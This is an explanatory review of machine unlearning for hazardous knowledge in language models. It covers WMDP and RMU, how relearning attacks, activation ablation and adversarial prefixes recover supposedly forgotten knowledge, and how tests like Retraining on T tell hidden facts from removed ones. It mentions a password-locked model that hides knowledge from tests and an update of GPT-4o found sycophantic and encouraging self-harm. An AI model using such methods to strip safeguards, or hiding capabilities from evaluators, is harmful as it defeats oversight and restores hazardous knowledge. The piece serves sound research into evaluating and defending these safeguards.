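# Relearning attacks and tamper-resistant unlearning of hazardous knowledge

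## Unlearning, open weights and the tests used on them

Machine unlearning is a family of methods for changing a trained AI model so that it no longer shows chosen knowledge, without retraining it from scratch. The *machine unlearning* entry in the glossary of NIST, the US standards institute, lists two uses for it, which are removing unwanted capabilities or knowledge from a model and meeting a person's request to have their records removed. If a language model has learned something hazardous or secret, such as how to make a virus spread more easily, or classified weapons data that a government deliberately trained it on, the practical question is whether anyone can remove that knowledge well enough to release the model to the public.

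### Weights and fine-tuning

A language model is a large collection of numbers, called weights or parameters, and a fixed procedure for using them to process text. The model reads text as tokens (words or pieces of words). Each layer of the network uses the weights to compute a long list of numbers, called activations, for every token, and the model then outputs a probability for each possible next token. Training sets the weights. The model predicts the next token of a passage, a loss function measures how little probability it gave to the correct token, and an algorithm called gradient descent adjusts each weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. Training a large model repeats these steps across trillions of tokens.

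*LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense*, a survey by Shankar, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2026), describes a model's knowledge as distributed over millions or billions of parameters and entangled there, so a fact has no separate entry to delete. Because the same weights serve many facts, an edit aimed at one fact can damage others. Retraining from scratch without the offending documents would remove the knowledge cleanly, and the survey treats the retrained model as the ideal that an unlearned model should match. Retraining large models is too expensive, so practical methods approximate the result.

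Most of those methods are a form of fine-tuning, which means further training of an existing model on a comparatively small dataset. So are most of the attacks on them. Full fine-tuning adjusts all the weights. Low-rank fine-tuning (LoRA) leaves the original weights alone and trains a small addition to them. If $W$ is one of the model's weight matrices, with $d$ rows and $d$ columns, the new matrix is

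$$W' = W + BA$$

where $B$ has $d$ rows and only $r$ columns, $A$ has $r$ rows and $d$ columns, and $r$ is small. With $d = 4{,}096$ and $r = 8$, training touches 65,536 numbers in place of about 16.8 million, or 0.4% of the matrix. That makes fine-tuning cheap in memory, and it means that someone with modest hardware can change how a fairly large model behaves.

### Why a release is final

An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download. Developers have decent reasons to publish them. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) lists outside auditing, research that needs access to a model's internals, and local use where sensitive data must stay on the premises. It also calls such releases one-directional, because a developer can release a closed model's weights at any time but cannot take them back.

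*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with two OpenAI models. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, and outside evaluators found the new version excessively sycophantic and prone to encouraging self-harm. OpenAI went back to the earlier version, which it could do because it controlled the servers. It cannot do the same with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model downloaded more than 3 million times a month from the hosting site Hugging Face, because existing copies will keep working. OpenAI could publish a corrected version, but Tse and colleagues point out that a fix for an open model works only where downstream users choose to adopt it, and people who want the hazardous version will not adopt the fix.

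Other safeguards for open-weight models are not much stronger. Closed models usually run behind filters that screen inputs and outputs, but anyone who holds the weights can leave the filters off. Training a model to refuse harmful requests puts the safeguard inside the weights, but users can remove it by fine-tuning, and according to Casper and colleagues, people have fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models for this purpose. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) rates safeguards as much easier to remove from open-weight models than from closed ones, and the technical safeguards update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) calls the available mitigations for open models immature. Tse and colleagues note, however, that the largest open models take substantial computing power and expertise to run and fine-tune, so the risk from these models is concentrated among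 well-resourced actors. This offers little reassurance about weapons design, because those actors include states.

Unlearning is appealing for open-weight models because it doesn't depend on filters or refusals. If the hazardous knowledge is really gone from the weights, the model can't output it even when the filters are off and the refusals are broken.

### Two ways to unlearn

An unlearning method typically starts from two collections of text. The forget set holds the knowledge that should go, and the retain set stands for the knowledge that should stay. The most direct way to use them is gradient difference. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, write its loss as

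$$\mathcal{L}_{GD} = -\mathcal{L}_{forget} + \alpha \, \mathcal{L}_{retain}$$

Training lowers this total. Because the first term has a minus sign, lowering it raises the model's ordinary loss on the forget set, so the model assigns less probability to the hazardous text. The second term is the ordinary loss on the retain set, weighted by $\alpha$. With $\alpha = 0$, only the forgetting term remains, and the method is known as gradient ascent. The loss on a hazardous sentence has no upper limit, so gradient ascent can keep raising it, and the model can lose its general abilities in the process.

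Shankar and colleagues read the literature as showing that gradient ascent moves the weights along a new path and leaves the underlying representations largely intact, rather than returning the model to its state before it was trained on the hazardous text. They also describe a "squeezing effect" in a related method, negative preference optimization. Because probabilities must add up to one, making one wording less likely makes others more likely, including paraphrases of what the model was supposed to forget.

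Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU) works on the activations in the middle of the network and ignores the output. Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *The WMDP Benchmark*, introduced it, and it became the method that most later work attacks or tries to beat. They pick a layer, draw a random vector $u$ of length one, and keep that vector fixed for the whole of training. The forget loss is

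$$\mathcal{L}_{forget} = \mathbb{E}_{x_f}\left[\frac{1}{L_f}\sum_{t \in x_f} \lVert M_{updated}(t) - c \cdot u \rVert^2\right]$$

Here $x_f$ is a passage from the forget set, $L_f$ is its length in tokens, and $M_{updated}(t)$ is the activation of the model under training at token $t$. The term is small when every token of hazardous text produces the same activation, $c \cdot u$, whatever the text is about. The number $c$ sets how large that activation should be. The retain loss is

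$$\mathcal{L}_{retain} = \mathbb{E}_{x_r}\left[\frac{1}{L_r}\sum_{t \in x_r} \lVert M_{updated}(t) - M_{frozen}(t) \rVert^2\right]$$

where $M_{frozen}$ is an untouched copy of the original model. This term penalizes any drift in the activations on harmless text. The full loss is $\mathcal{L}_{forget} + \alpha \, \mathcal{L}_{retain}$.

RMU makes a model forget virology by steering its activations toward a random vector. An earlier version steered them toward a direction meant to resemble a novice's understanding, but Li and colleagues found that the direction hardly mattered and that the effect came from making the activations very large. They think later layers struggle to process activations of that size. This is different from erasing facts. RMU also updates only three layers and leaves the rest of the network unchanged.

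### What WMDP measures

Researchers mostly test the unlearning of hazardous knowledge with the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark (WMDP), which comes from the same paper. It has 3,668 multiple-choice questions, of which 1,273 are on biology, 1,987 on cybersecurity and 408 on chemistry. The biology questions cover topics such as viral genetics, viral vectors and the history of bioweapons. Many of the cybersecurity questions ask the model to interpret code or network traffic, and the chemistry questions range from synthesis and purification to procurement. Academics and technical consultants wrote the questions at a cost of over $200,000, and at least two experts from different organizations checked each one.

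A public test of how to build weapons would itself be hazardous, so Li and colleagues collected questions about knowledge that is a precursor to, closely related to, or a component of the dangerous kind, and removed any that their experts flagged as sensitive. To check that the remaining questions were a good proxy for hazardous knowledge, they kept 122 of the removed biology questions as a private set. They found that one model, Zephyr-7B, scored about the same on the private and public questions, before and after RMU. This is reasonable support for the proxy in biology, though they tested only one model and one unlearning method.

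The WMDP benchmark covers only biology, chemistry and cybersecurity, although its paper opens by citing a White House order that also names radiological and nuclear weapons. A WMDP score, however good, is therefore at best indirect evidence about a model that contains nuclear secrets.

Each question has four options, so a model with no relevant knowledge scores about 25% by guessing. Li and colleagues applied RMU to the biology and cyber knowledge of three models and used MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam on academic subjects, to see what else the models lost.

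| Model | WMDP biology, before and after RMU | WMDP cyber, before and after | MMLU, before and after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Zephyr-7B | 63.7% → 31.2% | 44.0% → 28.2% | 58.1% → 57.1% |
| Yi-34B | 75.3% → 30.7% | 49.7% → 29.0% | 72.6% → 70.6% |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 74.8% → 34.0% | 52.0% → 30.8% | 68.2% → 67.1% |

Unlearning cut Zephyr-7B's biology score from 38.7 points above chance to 6.2. The drop in cyber looks smaller partly because the model started only 19 points above chance. The three older methods the team tried on Zephyr-7B all did worse, leaving WMDP scores higher and lowering MMLU scores more.

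Some damage does not show in the MMLU averages, however. Zephyr-7B's score on MMLU's virology questions fell from 52.4% to 25.9%, about chance, and its computer security score fell from 65% to 45%. RMU was meant to preserve textbook knowledge of both subjects. Li and colleagues used general Wikipedia text as the retain set, which provides little training signal for separating introductory virology from hazardous virology.

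Unlearning methods are still usually tested on WMDP and compared with RMU. *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (2026), for example, presents a newer method and compares it with RMU on WMDP's biology and cyber questions, with Zephyr-7B as one of its two models.

### What a low score leaves open

To score a model on WMDP, the tester gives it each question, compares the probabilities it assigns to the letters A, B, C and D, and counts the most probable letter as its answer. A score near 25% therefore shows that the model does no better than chance in this format, but not whether its weights still contain the information needed to pick the right letter. Deeb and Roger cite a case in which one team made a model unlearn the Harry Potter books, and later researchers recovered information by several means, including just changing the format of the questions.

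Li and colleagues recognized this problem and ran two further checks. They trained linear probes, which are simple classifiers, to predict the right answer from a model's activations, and the probes did only slightly better than chance. They also ran an automated search for strings of nonsense text that make a model answer. The search succeeded in under 50 steps on the original Yi-34B, while the unlearned model still produced gibberish after 2,500. They concluded from the probes that RMU does more than hide information superficially.

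This evidence is limited. The search covered only one biology prompt and one cyber prompt. The probes read activations, which RMU is designed to scramble, so they would be expected to fail whether or not the facts survive in the weights. Deeb and Roger raise a similar objection, and add that people have used hand-written prompts to get hazardous information from RMU models. Li and colleagues conceded that, with only three layers changed, RMU "perhaps obfuscates knowledge more than unlearns it". In an appendix, they reported that fine-tuning on the cyber forget set restored the lost performance. They had designed RMU for closed models, where the company can apply unlearning as the last step before serving the model, and they excluded attackers with access to the weights from their threat model.

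Much of the confusion in this literature comes from failing to distinguish three aims. The first is to make the model refuse to share knowledge it still has. The second is to make the knowledge hard to reach, so that neither ordinary questions nor lower-effort attacks bring it out, although the model still contains it. The third and most demanding is to remove the knowledge. Deeb and Roger explain removal with the founding year of the World Health Organization, 1948. If unlearning has truly removed this fact, the resulting weights should not differ in any predictable way from those that the same training and unlearning would produce in a world where the right answer was 1949. An RMU model can score 25% on WMDP and still fail this standard completely.

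Shankar and colleagues use slightly different categories: suppressing behaviour, weakening the internal representation, and true forgetting, where the model is equivalent to one that never saw the data. They regard true forgetting as the minimum meaningful defence for hazardous knowledge, but found no method that reliably achieves it. Deeb and Roger, by contrast, allow that safety may only require making information hard enough to access, though they warn that people tend to overestimate how hard they have made it. They ask anyone who proposes a new method to state whether it aims to remove information or to make it harder to access.

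For a closed model the looser goal may well be good enough, since the provider can watch for attacks and change the model when one succeeds. With open weights the attacker works in private and can make as many attempts as he can pay for. Casper and colleagues accept that enough fine-tuning on enough data will undo any model's safeguards, and that developers can realistically hope only to make this take enough work. How much is enough depends on what is being protected. Secrets are hard to protect this way, because once one attacker has done the work, everybody else can have a copy of the result.

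## How brief fine-tuning brings unlearned knowledge back

In a relearning attack, someone fine-tunes an unlearned model until the supposedly forgotten knowledge returns. *Unlearning or Obfuscating?* (Hu, Fu and colleagues, 2024) describes an attacker who needs only some text to train on and either the unlearned model's weights or an account with a company that lets customers fine-tune the model. The attacker doesn't have the original model or the whole forget set. The training is usually ordinary next-token prediction. Afterwards, the attacker asks the questions that the unlearned model couldn't answer.

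Researchers who run this attack compare the scores of the original, unlearned and relearned models on the same questions. If the relearned model scores close to the original, the attack worked. If the training text contains the answers, the model may simply have learned them again, as a model that never knew them would. If the text doesn't contain them, the answers were probably still in the weights after unlearning. Separating the two cases cleanly takes a special kind of test, but how closely the training text relates to the answers is a decent first guide. During 2024, researchers used text less and less related to the forgotten material.

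### Fragments of the forgotten text

In *Eight Methods to Evaluate Robust Unlearning in LLMs*, Lynch, Guo and colleagues (2024) attacked a version of Llama-2-7B, an open-weight model from Meta, that Ronen Eldan and Mark Russinovich had fine-tuned to unlearn the Harry Potter books. The fine-tuning text had generic terms in place of Potter-specific ones. Eldan and Russinovich measured the result with a score called Familiarity, for which GPT-4 judges how well a model continues a passage about Harry Potter. The unlearned model scored 77% lower than the original.

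Lynch and colleagues fine-tuned both models on excerpts from the first three books, first on 800 sentences (about 1% of the series) and then on 8,000 (about 10%). After fine-tuning on 8,000 sentences, the unlearned model came close to the original Llama-2's initial Familiarity score, though it still trailed an original model fine-tuned on the same sentences. This is fairly weak evidence that the knowledge had survived unlearning, because the model could have learned a lot from a tenth of the series. Hu and colleagues point out that the excerpts state the answers to some of the test prompts, such as one about who Harry's friends are.

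The same study found better evidence without any fine-tuning. The unlearned model did slightly better than the original on short-answer trivia about the books. Familiarity scores are higher when a model uses Potter-specific words, and the unlearning had trained the model to avoid exactly those words, so the 77% drop mostly reflected a change in vocabulary.

Hu and colleagues closed the loophole in the fine-tuning test by splitting the forget set in two. The attacker trains the model on a sample from one part, and the test covers only the other. For one version, they used TOFU, a benchmark of questions and answers about invented authors, whom a model can learn about only through fine-tuning. The researchers fine-tuned a small model, Phi-1.5, on TOFU, then used gradient ascent to make it unlearn 200 question-and-answer pairs about ten of the authors. The attacker's training text mentioned one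 book by each author, and the goal was to recover the titles of the others.

Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti, one of the invented authors, wrote "Promise by the Seine" and "Le Petit Sultan". The original model gave the second title when asked to complete a list of his books that began with the first. The unlearned model gave "Tensor Law", followed by babble. After fine-tuning on text that mentioned only "Promise by the Seine", it gave "Le Petit Sultan" again.

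A control experiment suggests that the unlearned model did not work out the missing titles from the fine-tuning text. A fresh Phi-1.5 that had not been trained on TOFU recovered none of them after fine-tuning on the same text, while the unlearned model recovered 40% after 30 training steps. By 60 steps, the unlearned model's success rate had fallen to 20% because it had started to overfit, producing made-up titles that resembled the one in the fine-tuning text.

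The Harry Potter version worked the same way. Hu and colleagues removed every sentence containing "Hermione" or "Granger" from the attacker's text, then asked questions whose answer was Hermione. When asked who campaigns for the rights of house-elves, the unlearned model answered "Emily" and the relearned model answered "Hermione Granger". After four times as much fine-tuning, the answer became "Dolores Umbridge".

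On both datasets, the attack recovered the missing keyword more than 70% of the time when the unlearning had been shallow, and less often when it had been deeper. A developer can therefore make a model somewhat more resistant by unlearning more deeply, but this weakens the model's general abilities.

### Public text on the same subject

Someone looking for weapons knowledge may have none of the forget set but can still read public articles on the subject. Hu and colleagues tested this scenario on Zephyr-7B and Llama-3-8B after unlearning the biology and cybersecurity material in the WMDP benchmark. They picked 15 WMDP questions and had GPT-4 write several paragraphs of general knowledge about the things each question mentioned, such as a virus, a protein or a person. GPT-4 then removed anything that gave away an answer, and the remaining text became the attacker's training set.

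The test used 70 WMDP questions, 40 on biology and 30 on cybersecurity, with the multiple-choice options removed so that the model had to write its own answers. GPT-4 graded each answer from 1 to 10. The average grade was 1.27 after unlearning by gradient ascent and 6.2 after relearning, which is about where it had been before unlearning. The paper doesn't specify which of the two models produced these figures. A second experiment, which used Zephyr-7B and did the unlearning through LoRA, gave similar results. The original model averaged 5.92. Gradient ascent lowered the average to 1.67, gradient difference to 1.09, and negative preference optimization (NPO) to 1, the lowest possible. Relearning raised all three to between 5.08 and 5.2.

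A grade of 6 may not represent much hazardous knowledge. GPT-4 was grading how well an answer addressed the question, and it graded generously. When asked how someone could compromise a smart home, the original Zephyr-7B listed several kinds of attack and got a 7, while the relearned model wrote a bland essay on smart-home security and got a 6. The grades show that the relearned model could write sensibly about these subjects again, where the unlearned one had produced strings of broken words. They are weaker evidence that its answers were correct and detailed.

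The subject of the training text mattered a great deal. In a further test, after gradient ascent, Hu and colleagues went back to WMDP's multiple-choice format and varied only the text:

| Fine-tuning text | WMDP accuracy afterwards |
| --- | --- |
| None | 24.67% |
| Gibberish | 25.05% |
| Relevant general knowledge, in German | 43.76% |
| Relevant general knowledge, in English | 47.79% |

Fine-tuning on gibberish restored none of the unlearned knowledge, so disturbing the weights is not enough to undo unlearning. German text restored nearly as much as English text, which suggests that the subject of the text mattered more than its wording.

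Hu and colleagues suggest a reason, starting from the loss that most unlearning methods use. For a passage $x$ from the forget set and a model with weights $w$, it has the form

$$L_u(x, w) = \frac{1}{|x|}\sum_{i=2}^{|x|} \ell_u(x_i \mid x_{<i}, w)$$

where $|x|$ is the number of tokens in the passage, $x_i$ is token number $i$, $x_{<i}$ is everything before it, and $\ell_u$ is a penalty that depends on the method. Training on this loss makes each token less likely given the ones before it. Nothing in it breaks the association between one part of the passage and another. If the model gets the first part back, the rest may follow.

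The researchers trained Llama-2-7B to memorize long strings of first names in which "Anthony Mark" appeared repeatedly, then made it unlearn strings containing the pair. The unlearned model never produced it. They then fine-tuned the model on passages cut off right after "Anthony", so "Mark" never appeared as a word to predict, yet "Mark" still became more likely after "Anthony". The attack eventually recovered the pair in every test when it had occurred seven times in the original training data, in 97% of tests with five occurrences, in 23% with three, and in none with one. This suggests that strongly linked facts come back together, while isolated ones may stay forgotten. A secret with few connections to public knowledge may therefore be somewhat harder to recover, but a toy experiment with names can't show how connected a real secret is.

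RMU behaved differently from the gradient-based methods. Relearning on the same sort of public text raised an RMU version of Zephyr-7B from 30.9% to 48.1% on multiple-choice questions, close to the original model's 51.8%. Its written answers hardly improved, going from 1.89 to 2.24 out of 10, and most of them were one repeated token. A second attack, designed for RMU, wiped the layer that RMU had corrupted before fine-tuning the model. This raised the score for written answers to 4.84, but multiple-choice accuracy reached only 40.3%, lower than with plain relearning. An attacker who knows that RMU was used can therefore get much more usable text, and multiple-choice accuracy alone can overstate what plain fine-tuning recovers.

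### Text from outside the forget set

The best-known result of this period comes from Łucki, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*. They attacked the RMU-treated version of Zephyr-7B that the WMDP team had published and two versions they trained themselves, one with NPO and the other with direct preference optimization (DPO). DPO is a standard way of training a model to prefer some answers over others, and here it was used to train the model to refuse questions on the hazardous topics. It served as a baseline because it is not meant to remove knowledge. The original Zephyr-7B scored 64.4% on WMDP's biology questions.

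| Method | WMDP biology before the attack | After fine-tuning on ten examples | Share of the lost accuracy regained |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| RMU | 29.9% | 61.6% | 92% |
| NPO | 29.5% | 52.7% | 66% |
| DPO | 27.9% | 57.0% | 80% |

The attack lowered MMLU scores by less than two points, so the models stayed useful. With 1,000 examples, all three recovered completely. By this measure, RMU was easier to undo than refusal training, even though it was promoted as going deeper than refusal.

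People often cite this as recovery from ten "unrelated" examples, the word used in the paper's abstract, but that description needs some qualification. The ten examples came from the retain set that accompanies WMDP, which excludes the hazardous material by construction but covers neighbouring subjects such as general biology. Li and colleagues had used a different retain set for RMU, made up of general Wikipedia text. Łucki and colleagues also fine-tuned on Wikipedia text, but the figures above are not from those runs. Passages of general biology are close in subject to the public articles that Hu and colleagues used, so the surprising part of the result is that ten were enough.

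Ten such passages are unlikely to have taught the model a third of a benchmark on hazardous virology, and Łucki and colleagues have evidence that they didn't. In a separate attack that left the weights unchanged, they compared the activations of the original and unlearned models on hazardous questions, found the direction in which unlearning had shifted them at each layer, and removed that component while the model ran. RMU's score rose to 64.7%, marginally above the original model's. Since this involved no training, the model must have had the answers already. Another attack deleted the 0.9% of RMU's weights that did much of the suppressing, which raised the score to 54.0%.

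One technique, reading answers directly from the intermediate activations, failed to recover the knowledge. It reached 31.8% accuracy at best for RMU, similar to what Li and colleagues had found with linear probes. So a probe can detect almost no knowledge in a model that recovers nearly all of it after fine-tuning on ten examples.

### The reply from the WMDP side

One WMDP author has replied that RMU was meant mainly for models that customers fine-tune through a company's interface, not for released weights. This fits the paper's plan to unlearn last, just before serving. RMU would then come after the customer's fine-tuning and could suppress any knowledge the fine-tuning had revived. Hu and colleagues do list fine-tuning through an interface as one of the attacker's two routes, but they assume that the company unlearns first and then serves the fine-tuned model without unlearning again.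 Łucki and colleagues also fine-tuned after unlearning, so neither experiment tested the order that the WMDP author had in mind. The reply is a fair defence of RMU in that setting, provided the company reruns the unlearning for every customer's model.

Customers of a closed model can still attack it with prompts. Łucki and colleagues adapted the kind of automated search that had failed in the WMDP paper to work against RMU. They searched for text to put before a question so that the model wouldn't detect a hazardous topic, and found prefixes that raised accuracy to 53.9%. Computing these prefixes required access to the weights, so an outsider would need a close copy of the model, or prefixes computed on another model that happened to work on this one. A model treated with RMU is therefore safer behind an interface than with its weights released, but still not safe.

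Developers can't rely on rerunning RMU after fine-tuning to protect released weights, because nobody can require a person who has downloaded a model to do it.

### Unlearning methods since 2024

The experiments so far used models and methods that are now at least two years old, so newer methods might have fixed the problem. The most systematic recent study of the question is Xu, Yue and colleagues (2026), in *Unlearning Isn't Deletion*, who compared several unlearning methods on two models, Yi-6B and Qwen-2.5-7B. They worked with abstracts, computer code and mathematics, not hazardous knowledge. Their main contribution is a way to classify what unlearning did to a model. If $E(\theta, T)$ is the score of a model with weights $\theta$ on a set of tasks $T$, they define

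$$\Delta_u(T) = E(\theta_0, T) - E(\theta_u, T), \qquad \Delta_r(T) = E(\theta_0, T) - E(\theta_r, T)$$

where $\theta_0$, $\theta_u$ and $\theta_r$ are the weights of the original, unlearned and relearned models. So $\Delta_u$ is what unlearning cost, and $\Delta_r$ is the part of the loss that remains after relearning. Forgetting is reversible if $\Delta_r$ is close to zero on tasks from the forget set. It is catastrophic if the model also lost what it was supposed to keep, meaning that $\Delta_u$ is large on the retain tasks too. A developer wants forgetting that is irreversible and not catastrophic.

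A single round of unlearning mostly produced reversible, non-catastrophic forgetting. One method combined gradient ascent with a term that keeps the model's outputs on retain data close to the original model's. It cut accuracy on the forget set from 78.9% to between 66.2% and 71.0%, depending on the settings, and one pass of fine-tuning over the forget set restored it to about 77%.

Xu and colleagues also put models through as many as 100 removal requests in a row. Some models collapsed on everything, yet relearning restored them fully. Jailbreak prompts, worked examples in the prompt and compressing the weights to lower precision had all failed to recover any knowledge from these models, so a developer who tried only those attacks would have concluded that the knowledge was gone. With more aggressive settings, the models permanently lost both the knowledge they were meant to forget and the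 knowledge they were meant to keep.

They also compared types of fine-tuning data, always matching the amount to the size of the forget set. The forget set restored a model fastest, while retain data and unrelated text worked more slowly, which broadly agrees with the 2024 results. Because the amount of data was fixed, "irreversible" in this study means irreversible with that much data, and a determined attacker can use more. The team found one case that was neither reversible nor catastrophic, and they call it only "seemingly irreversible", which seems appropriately cautious.

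A method from August 2026 gives a more direct test of progress. Toufikuzzaman, Mousavi and Lee (2026), in *BLADE*, set out to fix gradient ascent's habit of pushing without limit. For every token in the forget set, their loss is

$$\max\left(0,\; \tau \log V - H(p_t)\right)$$

Here $p_t$ is the model's probability distribution over tokens at position $t$, $H$ is its entropy, which measures how evenly the probability is spread, and $V$ is the model's vocabulary size. Entropy is highest, at $\log V$, when every token is equally likely. With $\tau = 0.7$, the loss raises entropy to 70% of that maximum and then stops. Between these steps, the method repairs any damage to retained knowledge.

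BLADE does well against attackers who can only write prompts. On a one-billion-parameter model unlearned on TOFU, two jailbreak prompts recovered forgotten answers less than 3% of the time. But when Toufikuzzaman and colleagues fine-tuned their unlearned models on the forget set for a single pass, BLADE's overall score, which combines forgetting with retained ability, fell by 69% on average, from a little over 0.8 to roughly 0.25. PDU, a competing method from 2025, lost 61%. BLADE's final score was about the same as that of the weakest working method in their one-billion-parameter tests, which left the model assigning the "forgotten" answers a probability of around 85%.

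This was a small test that used one random seed and facts about invented authors, and the attacker had the entire forget set. Some of the recovery was surely plain reteaching, but it took only a single pass. Toufikuzzaman and colleagues attribute this to a weakness in their own method, which changes the model just enough that the forgotten text stops appearing and leaves no margin. They suggest creating that margin by including an adversary in training. The survey by Shankar and colleagues, which covers gradient-based work up to the middle of 2026, found that the standard benchmarks, including WMDP and TOFU, still don't certify that knowledge stays gone under relearning. A new method can therefore top those benchmarks even if its developers never ran a relearning attack.

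## Telling hidden facts from removed facts

A model that answers correctly after a relearning attack may have learned the answers during the attack, in which case its accuracy is not evidence that the unlearning failed.

Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive*, showed that this problem occurs in practice. They wrote 2,000 multiple-choice questions about TOFU's 200 invented authors and fine-tuned Phi-1.5 on 100, 200 or 500 of them. Phi-1.5 was released before TOFU, so it had never seen these facts, yet its accuracy on the other questions rose significantly. Feng and colleagues attribute the rise to spurious correlations in the benchmark, which let a model guess some answers from others. Part of the cause may be simpler. A set of 500 questions about 200 people must include several about the same person, and some of the test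 questions may have been about those people too. Either way, an evaluator who saw this rise in an unlearned model could easily mistake it for recovered knowledge.

A prompt found by search might also supply answers instead of recovering them from the model. The prefix that Łucki and colleagues found against RMU was 100 tokens long. With a vocabulary of about 32,000 tokens, such a prefix can carry roughly $100 \times \log_2 32{,}000 \approx 1{,}500$ bits of information. Specifying the right option for 55% of some 1,300 four-option questions takes about $1{,}300 \times 2 \times 0.55 = 1{,}430$ bits. The prefix was therefore long enough to encode those answers, but the search used fewer than ten questions, so the prefix seems unlikely to contain the answers to all the others.

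Feng and colleagues also trained a copy of Llama-3.2-1B on the WMDP biology test until it overfitted, then searched for a prefix that worked on that copy. The prefix raised the ordinary Llama-3.2-1B's score from 39.9% to 53.8%. They take this as a sign that a prefix can put knowledge into a model, but the prefix might also have drawn out knowledge that the ordinary model had and seldom used, and the score alone isn't enough to distinguish these explanations.

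An older test measures how quickly an unlearned model relearns the material. If it needs far fewer training steps than a model that never knew the material, it probably still had some of it. Deeb and Roger point out that this comparison requires a model that never knew the material. For anything learned in pretraining, the first and by far the largest round of training, getting such a model requires a second pretraining run. Hu and colleagues could make the comparison only because their material was about invented authors, which the model had not learned about in pretraining.

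### Retraining on T

Deeb and Roger avoid this problem with a test they call Retraining on T (RTT). The test uses independent facts that the model knows. Facts are independent if someone who had all but one of them, plus the rest of the training data, couldn't realistically guess the missing one. The evaluator splits the facts at random into two sets, T and V, and unlearns both. An attacker then fine-tunes the model on T, and the evaluator measures its accuracy on V.

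Suppose T includes the year Juan Carlos I became King of Spain (1975) and V includes the year Pac-Man came out (1980). Nobody could work out the second date from the first. If the model can't give either date after unlearning, but gives the Pac-Man date correctly after retraining on T, that date must have been in its weights all along.

The attack can work because the same unlearning procedure acted on both T and V. If the procedure only gave the model a general tendency to avoid these facts, training on T weakens that tendency, and the facts in V come back too. If the procedure erased the facts, the retrained model will try to answer the questions about V but can only guess.

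Behind the test is a formal version of the idea that the weights shouldn't depend on whether the World Health Organization dates from 1948 or 1949. Let $Y$ be the right answer, $\theta$ the weights after ordinary training and $U$ the unlearning procedure. Unlearning has removed the fact if and only if

$$I(U(\theta), Y) = 0$$

Here $I$ is mutual information, which measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another:

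$$I(U(\theta), Y) = H(Y) - H(Y \mid U(\theta))$$

$H(Y)$ is the uncertainty about the answer before anyone examines the weights, and $H(Y \mid U(\theta))$ is the uncertainty that remains afterwards. With two equally likely years, $H(Y)$ is one bit. The mutual information is also one bit if the unlearned weights still determine the year, since no uncertainty remains, and zero if they contain no information about it, since the full bit remains.

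This standard is very strict because it covers every way of reading the weights, including ones nobody has invented. Nobody can check it directly on a real model either, since that would take many training runs in worlds with different answers. The criterion applies only to questions that a model can't answer from general knowledge. A model with general knowledge of the WHO can rule out a founding date a million years ago, and unlearning shouldn't have to prevent that.

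Deeb and Roger therefore replace the criterion with a contest between a developer and an attacker. The developer looks for the procedure

$$U^* = \arg\min_U \max_{\text{Attack}} \; \mathbb{E}_{(V,T)}\left[\text{Accuracy}_V\big(\text{Attack}_T(U_{T \cup V}(\theta))\big)\right]$$

The developer unlearns T and V, the attacker then uses T to attack the unlearned model, and the evaluator scores the attacked model on V, averaging over random splits. The attacker chooses the attack that maximizes this average, and the developer wants an unlearning procedure that keeps it low even under that attack.

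### What a failed attack leaves open

If RTT succeeds and T contains no clue to V, the information must have been in the weights. A failure doesn't prove that the information is gone, because another attack that the formula allows might still succeed.

RTT could miss facts that are hidden rather than removed. In Deeb and Roger's example, an unlearning method might hide each fact in a separate part of the network, such as a different layer. Undoing the suppression of the facts in T would then do little to restore those in V. A method that makes the model hard to fine-tune could also produce a low score without removing any facts.

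The discussion under Roger's post *The case for unlearning that removes information from LLM* includes a harder case, in which someone trains a model to forget hazardous information unless the prompt contains a password, and also makes the model robust to fine-tuning. RTT would not detect the information, although anyone with the password could retrieve it. The scenario depends on robustness to fine-tuning, which, according to the same discussion, is hopeless against an attacker with full access and decent resources.

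One reader of the post worried that RTT might also err in the other direction, by counting removed facts as hidden. Perfectly removing everything about Harry Potter from a model might leave a hole of exactly that shape, and a little fine-tuning on Potter text could then restore the knowledge. A reply in the thread said that an attacker could exploit the hole just as the fine-tuning did. For instance, if a developer replaced every fact about Harry Potter with its opposite, an attacker who noticed could recover the facts by reversing the answers. The formal criterion implies the same, since a hole whose shape determines what used to fill it still carries the information.

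Deeb and Roger tested whether RTT can find hidden knowledge by hiding some themselves. They invented names and birth dates and fine-tuned only the first half of a model's layers on them, until it answered 98% correctly. Then they ran unlearning on only the second half, which left the facts intact in the first. They also trained the model to keep other invented birthdays, so it had to suppress particular people's dates rather than birthdays in general. Accuracy fell to 35% on the "forgotten" birthdays and was 82% on the others. RTT quickly raised accuracy on the forgotten ones to 83%. They say it is unclear how well this carries over to knowledge that unlearning hides in a less contrived way.

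### The experiments on real facts

The main experiments used Llama 3 8B and four datasets.

| Dataset | Facts | Where the model learned them |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Years | Major events of the 20th century and their dates | Pretraining |
| MMLU | Exam questions, grouped into categories with little overlap | Pretraining |
| WMDP-Deduped | Biology and cybersecurity questions from WMDP | Pretraining |
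| Random Birthdays | Random names with random years of birth | Fine-tuning |

Deeb and Roger had to filter WMDP aggressively before using it, and kept only 785 of the 3,260 biology and cybersecurity questions. Some of the original questions test a skill, such as working out what a piece of code returns, and others repeat each other. Two ask about the purpose of the same program in a 2014 Jeep Cherokee. If one were in T and the other in V, the attack would teach the model the answer.

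In each dataset they used five groups of 157 facts. One group served as V and the other four (628 facts) as T, and they ran the test for two choices of V. They used three unlearning methods: gradient difference, RMU, and a method they call Random Incorrect Answer, which trains the model on a statement of each wrong option. They unlearned the facts using plain sentences that GPT-4o had written from the questions, but retrained and tested the model with multiple choice. The unlearning could therefore succeed only if it worked on the fact itself and not just on one way of asking about it.

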